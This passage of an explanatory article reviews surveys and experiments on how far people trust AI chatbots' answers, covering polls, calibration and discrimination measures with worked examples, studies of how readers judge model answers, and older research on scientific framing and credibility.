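Nearly half the public thinks that chatbots look up exact answers, yet most people don't say they trust them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults reached by random dialling. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), from a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, used a probability panel of 1,036. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) used the same kind of panel a few months earlier. Together with Verasight's poll, these surveys show how much the answers depend on a question's wording.

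| Pollster | Dates of survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? | Most or almost all of the time 21%, only some of the time 49%, hardly ever 27% |
| AP-NORC | July and August 2026 | How confident are you that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual? | Extremely or very 9%, not very or not at all 49% |
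| NORC | November 2025 | In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI? | A lot 5%, some 45%, not much 31%, none 19% |
| Verasight | April 2025 | How much of the time can you trust AI to provide correct information? | At least most of the time 38%, some of the time 51%, none of the time 12% |

A journalist could use this table to report that 9% of Americans trust AI, or that 50% do. The first figure leaves out people who are somewhat confident, and the second includes people with only "some" trust. Neither is wrong, but a reader learns very little from either without seeing the answer options.

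Quinnipiac asked the same question in April 2025, the month of Verasight's poll, and again in 2026, and got much the same result both times, so a change over time doesn't explain the gap between the two pollsters. Verasight offered three answers above "some of the time" and Quinnipiac offered two, and the extra option may have led more people to choose a higher answer. Verasight's sample may also have included more people who use AI.

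AP-NORC appears to have asked the same confidence question in the summer of 2024, when about two-thirds of adults were not very or not at all confident, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. By 2026 that share had fallen to 49%. Distrust seems to have declined, although few people have become highly confident. In another question from 2024, only 8% thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts.

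Taken literally, some of these answers underestimate chatbots. A chatbot that is right eight times in ten deserves trust "most of the time", so the 27% who told Quinnipiac "hardly ever" are too pessimistic if they had ordinary questions to a current chatbot in mind. "Only some of the time" is harder to judge. The home cook might choose it because she thinks most answers are wrong, or because she would sensibly trust a chatbot on grammar but not on medicine.

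### Why people use what they say they distrust

Meanwhile, more people are using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026 and that six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites Pew's figure of 49% for the use of any chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Some of the increase may be due to a change in who was asked, because before 2026 Pew asked the question only of people who had heard of chatbots.

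The same article gives a percentage with the wrong base. It says that 42% of adults who used chatbots used them to search for information, but according to Pew's report, about four in ten of *all* adults did so. The article's wording would mean that about a fifth of all adults searched this way. Pew's figure is about twice that, and amounts to more than four-fifths of chatbot users.

People who use AI trust it more than people who don't, which partly explains the contradiction between use and trust that Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, called "striking". In NORC's November 2025 survey, 80% of people who used AI every day in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Among all users, the figure works out to about two-thirds. A national average also includes the 38% who never use AI, many of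 whom may avoid it because they distrust it. In Pew's survey, most people who didn't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons.

Still, some people must be using AI without much trust. Quinnipiac found that 51% of adults had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% trusted its information at least most of the time. Even if everyone in the 21% was also in the 51%, at least 30% of adults have used AI for research but don't trust it most of the time. They may not be relying on it too much, since someone can use a chatbot to get the name of a disease or a first list of books, then check elsewhere. However, only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

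Among areas of science, health has the most detailed polling. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports that 22% of 5,111 adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes in October 2025. Among these users, 48% called the information highly convenient, but only 18% called it highly accurate, and 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of people who consulted doctors and other health care providers rated the information highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites.

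Eight months later, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of adults had used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. That doesn't prove a rise from 22%, because the second survey listed reasons and counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for one of them. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. People can find an answer helpful without thinking it highly accurate, for instance because it explains a doctor's diagnosis in plainer words. But a quarter of all adults had used chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer could do more harm in those cases.

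Frequent users rate chatbots' health information as more accurate. Among people who got it often or extremely often, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it sometimes or rarely. It is equally possible that using chatbots makes people too trusting, that people who got good answers kept coming back, or that frequent users have learned which questions to ask. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Following the same people over time would help, as would checking the answers they received.

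A survey of language model users by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center comes closer to measuring actual mistakes. In the survey, 70% of users were satisfied with the models' accuracy. The center also asked half of the sample whether they had ever made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model, and 23% said yes. More than half of those said it had not happened very often. Only 261 people answered this question, so the margin of error is 7 points, and it covered only mistakes that people had noticed.

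### Beliefs about minds

Surveys about whether chatbots have feelings or consciousness have produced some of the most misleading headlines. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67% gave it at least some chance. A headline could easily misreport this as "two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious", when the 67% includes everyone who gave it any chance at all.

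But the median rating was only about 16 out of 100. The 67% consists of everyone who chose anything above the bottom of the scale, so a rating of 2 counts the same as a rating of 100. About 33 of every 100 participants ruled out experience altogether. Since half of the ratings were at or below the median, roughly another 17 rated ChatGPT above the minimum but no higher than about 16. These 17 are counted in the two-thirds majority, though most of them probably wouldn't say that ChatGPT is conscious.

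The finding still shows that many people won't rule out that ChatGPT has experiences. A fair headline would be that most people think it probably has none, but few are certain. Even that goes a little beyond the data, since a rating of 16 on a scale isn't the same as a 16% probability.

Answer options have a similar effect. In spring 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,169 adults whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient, which they defined as capable of positive and negative experiences. Of them, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. Excluding the unsure respondents would have raised the yes share to 31%. Counting everyone who did not say no would have raised it to 58%, not far from Colombatto and Fleming's 67%. When most people have rarely thought about a subject, a question without a "not sure" option forces them to invent an opinion, and the surveyor can't tell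 invented opinions from real ones.

Some surveys measure only how a chatbot appears to users. Elon University's researchers asked users whether the model they use most "acts like it" understands them. Seventy percent said yes, including 30% who said it did so only a small amount of the time and 13% who said much of the time. A user could answer yes while being sure that the chatbot doesn't understand them.

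None of these results can show that the public is wrong, because there is no accepted test for consciousness. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) suggests comparing public beliefs with expert views as the best available substitute, but adds that it isn't clear which experts should count. He describes the public as highly sceptical at present, which fits a median of 16 better than a two-thirds majority. He also treats the opposite mistake as serious, because a great deal of suffering could follow if some AI systems became sentient and people refused to believe it.

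### Oneself and other people

People tend to think that ChatGPT influences others more than it influences them. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect, and they had found it with news and advertising long before chatbots. When people in a representative sample use the same scale to rate others as more influenced than themselves, they can't all be right, because they are also the "other people" being rated.

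Surveys about AI in general show similar gaps. In 2023, 70% of AIMS respondents agreed that AI may be harmful to people in the United States, but only 59% agreed that it may be harmful to them personally. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people worried that it might make their own job obsolete. These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because AI could harm some Americans without harming most of them. A person can consistently believe that AI may harm others but not themselves.

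People's tendency to see overtrust in chatbots as other people's problem matters to anyone who plans to correct it. A cook who asks a chatbot about rice may agree that people trust chatbots too much and still not check the answer, because she doesn't think she is one of those people. A survey that asks whether "the public" trusts ChatGPT too much will therefore mostly measure what respondents think of others. It is better to ask respondents what they did the last time a chatbot gave them an answer that mattered.

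### Whether the surveys show overestimation

The surveys don't show that Americans in general overestimate chatbots. Most people express limited trust in chatbots' reliability, and a sizeable minority express almost none. Beliefs about reliability matter most for everyday use. The results on intelligence and AGI could reflect overestimation, a reasonable view of what chatbots can do, or guesswork.

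The surveys give better evidence of two narrower problems. Many people, including regular users, misunderstand how a chatbot produces an answer, and *Mata v. Avianca* shows what that can lead to. A minority of users also say they have already made a bad decision by relying on wrong information. Both problems can exist in a population that tells pollsters it doesn't trust AI, because a person may distrust AI in general but believe a particular answer, especially if it agrees with what she expected.

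A better survey would ask for a number, such as how many of ten questions about storing food a named chatbot would answer correctly. Researchers could then put ten such questions to the same version of that chatbot and compare its score with respondents' estimates. If the chatbot gets eight right, someone who expected nine overestimated it slightly, and someone who expected three underestimated it badly. Researchers would have to show respondents the answers to find out whether they can also tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

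## Measuring whether people trust the right answers

To test trust in single answers, a researcher shows people a chatbot's answers one at a time, asks how likely each is to be right, and compares their ratings with which answers were right.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the home cook rates her ten answers about storing food this way. Researchers can also work out the language model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible replies, but the cook doesn't see those numbers.

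| Answer about | Right or wrong | Cook's confidence | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked rice | Wrong | 100% | 60% |
| Tinned fish | Wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Hard cheese | Right | 80% | 90% |
| Cut melon | Right | 80% | 60% |
| Raw chicken | Right | 100% | 90% |
| Eggs | Right | 100% | 90% |
| Milk | Right | 100% | 90% |
| Bread | Right | 100% | 90% |
| Soup | Right | 100% | 60% |
| Cooked beans | Right | 100% | 60% |

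Her ratings average 94%, but only eight of the ten answers are right. Researchers usually measure this kind of mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the difference in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

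The cook was certain of seven answers and six of them were right, a difference of 14 points. She gave three others an 80% chance of being right, and two were, a difference of 13 points. Her ECE is 0.7 × 0.143 + 0.3 × 0.133, or 0.14. The model gave five answers a 90% chance, and all of them were right. It gave the other five a 60% chance, and three were right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05. The calibration gap is the reader's ECE minus the model's, here 0.09. The vertical bars in the formula remove any minus sign, so someone who trusted the chatbot too little could also have an ECE of 0.14.

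For discrimination, the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). The name comes from a graph, but the number is a probability. If someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

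Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. The cook was certain of the rice answer, so no right answer can outrank it, but six tie with it. Each tie counts as half, which makes 3. Six right answers outrank the fish answer and two tie with it, which makes 7. Her AUC is 10 ÷ 16, or 0.625. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC is 13 ÷ 16, or 0.8125, so the discrimination gap is about 0.19.

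If the cook lowered every rating by 14 points, her average rating would fall to 80% and her ECE would fall almost to zero. Her AUC would stay at 0.625, because the answers would still be in the same order, with rice among those she trusted most.

### Readers and real chatbot answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both gaps with real answers. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, and Steyvers described the results in an article by UC Irvine (2025), the team's university.

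The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini give short answers to trivia questions. For multiple choice, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". The models then wrote explanations of their answers.

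In all, 301 people in the United States took part online. Each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. The other 179 read explanations in which the researchers varied the length and how much doubt was expressed. The "matched wording" rows below cover these 179 people's estimates when the wording fitted the model's real confidence.

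| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

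With ordinary explanations, readers' AUC was about 0.6 for all three models. This means that, given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were wrong, but little of that information reached readers.

The calibration gap varied more. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident, but only 0.02 for the trivia questions.

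The choice of questions also made readers look more overconfident than they might be in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of the model's confidence, which meant including many that were hard for the model. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who correctly expected it to get 85% of trivia questions right would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't fully explain the overestimation, though, because PaLM 2 was right about as often on the selected questions (50%) as on the full test (51%), and readers still overestimated it badly.

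People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, those who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, but the difference was too small to count as evidence of better judgment.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. Participants trusted the model too much, but they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, so agreeing with it was still the better choice for most of them.

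### Longer explanations and stated doubt

In the second experiment, each model worded its answers in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. When there was no explanation, the reader saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

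Readers trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and bare statements least. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers treated as no difference. If the chatbot gave the cook three paragraphs on the bacteria in rice, she would probably believe the ten-day figure more firmly but be no better at seeing that it was wrong.

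The wording of doubt clearly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a chatbot expressed doubt only when the model's confidence was low. They used the ratings they had already collected rather than building such a chatbot, and kept only those in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept the "not sure" ratings for answers in which the model's confidence was 65% or less, and the "sure" ratings for answers above 75%.

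Among these ratings, readers' AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, and calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which probably makes these figures look better than they should. But when they averaged over all the cut-off points they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

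With matched wording, participants judged the answers better but chose the right option no more often, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is right. In the experiment they had only their own knowledge to use, whereas the cook could look up the rice on a food safety website.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. One is that human raters prefer long, confident replies. The other is that, once the model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

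### What may have changed with newer models

The three models are old by December 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published a replication with current ones. Newer models answer many more questions of this kind correctly. If people's confidence has stayed about the same, they now overestimate chatbots less on such questions, and may even underestimate them. The finding on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones may hold up better, since newer models also write their wrong answers in fluent, well-organised prose.

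Researchers have retested whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found in a preregistered study (with its plan recorded in advance) that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Two models did better than the human who took the same test.

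Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. A chatbot that rates its own reply may therefore rate it too highly.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the AUC of models' confidence is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That is well above the 0.6 for Steyvers and colleagues' readers but far from perfect. In the paper's simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, cutting a model's errors from 25% to 5% of its answers required withholding 52% of its correct ones. A reader can't do better than such a signal allows without some knowledge of their own or a second source.

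### From one answer to the next

People judge a chatbot's answers partly by its earlier ones. If it has been right about cheese and milk, the cook will probably trust it more about rice. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of inference. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

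For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For instance, they saw no connection between a question about a television sitcom and basic arithmetic. The researchers concentrated on the pairs where people did change their estimates, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted that people change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

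Wrong answers to easy questions seem to be particularly damaging to people's trust in an AI system. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower them. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI system's weaknesses first later underestimated it. Someone who has watched a chatbot fail at a spelling puzzle may also distrust its answers about chemistry, although the two abilities are largely unrelated.

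People also generalise too far from a model's correct answers. Meta's Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about income and saving, then got a simple sum wrong. Participants who had seen the economics answer had become more confident that the model would get the sum right, which would have been a sensible inference about a human expert.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of real users. When users were assumed to rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4's performance matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When the threshold was 99%, which made misplaced confidence count much more heavily, GPT-4 came last. The researchers conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence. That could well happen, because a model that gets more right gives people more to generalise from, but the evidence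 is thin. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and no real people used GPT-4 in the comparison.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied how much people expect an AI's ability to vary by topic. In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the human and AI partners so that they did about equally well on each topic.

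A third of the workers never learned the true scores. On average, they expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner by 0.8. The other workers saw the true scores after every set and adjusted their estimates within about six sets, but at the end they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

These workers also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Someone who imagines that an AI has a single level of ability can trust it too much on its worst topics and too little on its best.

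Matching the partners' scores makes this a fair test of bias, but it also makes the AI unusual, because the researchers copied the human scores by choosing language models separately for each topic. A single chatbot might have more even abilities than this combination of models, in which case the expectation would be less mistaken.

### Credited intelligence and taking advice

Believing that a chatbot is intelligent should matter most when the chatbot disagrees with the user. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could then change their answer. They also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence,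 such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

When the advice contradicted their answers, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often. Those who credited it with more capacity to feel switched slightly less often, perhaps because they thought an emotional adviser less reliable on facts. The researchers found strong evidence that people who thought ChatGPT conscious were not more willing to take its advice, even though they said they trusted it more. People worried about overreliance on factual answers should therefore pay more attention to beliefs about intelligence than to beliefs about feelings. The researchers acknowledge that advice about a relationship might be different.

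The researchers took the advice they presented as ChatGPT's from people who had done the task before. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first choices, so switching made no difference to their accuracy, which was 63% before and after. The real ChatGPT would probably have known the populations of large countries better than most people do, so it would be unfair to call the participants gullible for switching. The study is correlational. Crediting ChatGPT with intelligence may make people take its advice, or people who already find its advice useful may credit it with intelligence.

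Participants didn't become warier as the task went on. They took 57% of the conflicting advice in the first half and 60% in the second, and those who happened to get better advice didn't follow it more. They never learned whether the advice had been right, so they had no way to improve their judgement. With many everyday questions, people don't find out either. If the cook eats eight-day-old rice and feels fine, she may conclude that the chatbot was right.

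Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers about where they look for health information, which gives an idea of what people do outside an experiment. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source, so at least 18 had followed it without checking.

This looks like overreliance, but both figures were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. People who ignore an answer have no reason to check it, so a low rate of checking can also be a sign of low trust. The survey didn't establish whether the advice was right, and 63 people are too few for precise percentages.

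### Whether an AI label changes trust

In two experiments from the early days of ChatGPT, people did not trust answers more when the answers were labeled as AI-written or shown in a familiar chat window. This suggests that they did not trust answers merely because an AI had written them.

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people short texts from either Wikipedia or GPT-3.5 on subjects such as Canada and the Academy Awards. Each participant saw the texts in ChatGPT's interface, in Wikipedia's or as plain text. Neither the interface nor whether Wikipedia or GPT-3.5 had written the texts made much difference to how credible people found them, although participants found the AI's texts clearer and more engaging. The researchers had found no major errors in the AI's texts, so equal trust was about right. The experiment can't show how credible readers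 would have found a text with a mistake in it.

In an experiment by the economists Buchanan and Hickman, participants judged whether a paragraph was accurate and could pay for a fact-check. According to *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE*, a post by one of the two on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, readers were more likely to buy the check when a label named the paragraph's author, but they were no more suspicious of ChatGPT than of a human author. Readers who saw either label also trusted their own judgement less than readers who saw none. Without a label, readers trusted paragraphs more if they believed a person had written them.

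These results are evidence against a general tendency to believe whatever comes from an AI. They don't contradict Kelly and colleagues, because the workers in that study were predicting trivia scores rather than reading a finished text. Buchanan regards the extra fact-checks as good, and they may be, but whether they improve anyone's beliefs depends on which paragraphs people check.

### Why lower trust is not better trust

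Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reader accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Since she also rejects 2 wrong answers, she makes 78 correct decisions. Her correct decisions can be counted the same way after she sees a blanket warning that chatbots make mistakes, a cue that marks the answers most likely to be wrong, or any other remedy.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
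|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 | 18 | 78 | 81% |
| Blanket warning | 60 | 14 | 66 | 81% |
| Cue on doubtful answers | 74 | 8 | 86 | 90% |

The reader accepts 74 answers after the warning and 82 with the cue, compared with 94 before. After the warning, she rejects 16 right answers along with 4 wrong ones, and the answers she still believes are no more reliable than before. A researcher who measured only trust would miss this and conclude that the warning worked better than the cue.

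The warning hasn't changed her discrimination either. When people just accept or reject answers, the AUC is the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. It is 0.525 both without a remedy (95% and 10%) and after the warning (75% and 30%). The cue raises it to 0.76, which is within the range that models' own confidence can reach.

A reader who accepted everything would make 80 correct decisions, more than this reader makes without a remedy and far more than she makes after the warning. Accepting everything is still a poor habit if some mistakes are dangerous. The table gives equal weight to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one, but food poisoning is worse than throwing out good rice. With these numbers, the blanket warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a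 right one, which may well be true of rice but not of most trivia.

The reader could also check the answers she doubts instead of rejecting them. She would check 26 answers and find 6 mistakes after the warning, compared with 18 answers and 12 mistakes with the cue. If checking always gave her the right answer, she would end up with 86 correct beliefs after the warning and 92 with the cue. With neither, she would check the 6 answers she doubted and end up with 82. So a blanket warning can help people who check what they doubt, although most of the answers they check will be correct.

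As chatbots become more accurate, blanket warnings become harder to justify. The next table assumes the reader keeps accepting the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones.

| Right answers out of 100 | No remedy | Blanket warning | Cue on doubtful answers | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 76.3 | 50 |
| 80 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 80 |
| 90 | 86.5 | 70.5 | 89.3 | 90 |
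| 95 | 90.8 | 72.8 | 90.9 | 95 |

If the chatbot were right less than half the time, the warning would increase the number of correct decisions. At 80% accuracy, the reader makes 12 fewer correct decisions with the warning than without it. At 95% she makes 18 fewer, and the warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

Even a good cue becomes less useful as answers become more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and it still leads the reader to reject some right answers. Above about 89% accuracy, accepting everything gives more correct decisions than following the cue. At 95%, the cue is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. So the cook should still want a cue for questions about rice, but she could do without one in a pub quiz.

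## Experiments on scientific framing outside chatbots

People decide whether to believe an answer partly by how scientific it seems. Psychologists were studying this well before ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, they added scientific material to a text without giving readers any more reason to believe it, and measured whether readers judged the text more favorably.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

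The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2008, when the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of both included a claim that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which gives some information about where the effect happens but not why.

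Weisberg's team had 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts rate explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. Among novices, adding neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but good explanations only went from 0.86 to 0.90. Novices still preferred the good explanations, but by less than half as much as they did without the neuroscience. The students also rated bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was added.

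Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 participants, from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among less expert participants, but this time it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. The team had hoped for 1,000 participants, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

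The same researchers had also been running a classroom version at the University of Göttingen since 2008, in which adding neuroscience lowered the ratings of good explanations instead of raising them. Each of 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Good explanations scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones scored about zero either way. Online participants with similar education rated the curse of knowledge explanations in much the same way, so the result may be due more to that example than to the students.

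Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's judgements, raising them by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average.

Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. He chose one abstract at random and added a sentence with an equation and the claim that the researchers had developed a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects", which had nothing to do with either paper.

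Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100, and the added sentence raised their ratings by 4.7 points on average, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

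The effect was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't evaluate an equation, but he acknowledges that the groups may differ in other ways. Some participants may also have reasonably inferred from a misleading sentence that the study had involved more work, as studies with a mathematical model usually do.

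### Brain images and graphs

The evidence that scientific pictures persuade readers is weaker than the evidence for scientific wording. An influential experiment from 2008 suggested that readers found the reasoning in short articles more convincing when a brain image appeared beside the text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) found that nobody had replicated it. They ran ten experiments and combined the results with those of the original. The image raised ratings by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

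Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. They note that Weisberg's experiments, which people sometimes cite as evidence for this idea, used no images. They also argue that a brain image can persuade readers legitimately, through the information it conveys.

Presentation order may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2013 experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image improved ratings by half a standard deviation when participants had already seen a version without one. When they saw the image first, it made no difference. Outside a laboratory, people rarely compare the same text with and without scientific framing.

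The evidence that graphs persuade is also weak. Tal and Wansink reported in *Blinded with Science* (2016) that a simple graph made readers more likely to believe that a drug worked, even though the graph added no information to the text. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) tried to replicate this in four experiments with 623 people in all. Text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. If anything, the graph helped people understand the drug's effect slightly better.

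### Scientists, gurus and doctors

Attributing a meaningless statement to a scientist can make it seem more credible. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) attributed meaningless but profound-sounding statements at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru. The scientist's photograph had a chalkboard in the background and the guru's had stars. 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the statements' credibility on a seven-point scale.

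Participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the guru's (0.41 standard deviations), and the scientist's rating was higher in every country. Religious participants also favoured the scientist, but by less. When the researchers counted only the first statement each person rated, the gap was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, so the gap doesn't depend on people comparing the two.

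Hoogeveen and colleagues report that 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. But the median response was the midpoint, which many people may have chosen because they weren't sure. In a sample of 301 of these participants, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) found average ratings of 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the guru, where 4 is the midpoint. On average, people were close to neutral about the scientist and mildly sceptical of the guru. The experiment had no version without a named source, so it can't show how much attribution to the scientist raised ratings and how much attribution to the guru lowered them.

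In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared several marks of expertise on medical posts written in the style of the social network X. They recruited 180 people in 27 countries, most of them in their twenties, and measured how far each post changed a person's belief in a medical statement. On average, people moved about 18% of the way from their earlier opinion to complete belief when the sender's display name included "Dr." or "MD", and hardly moved when it had no title.

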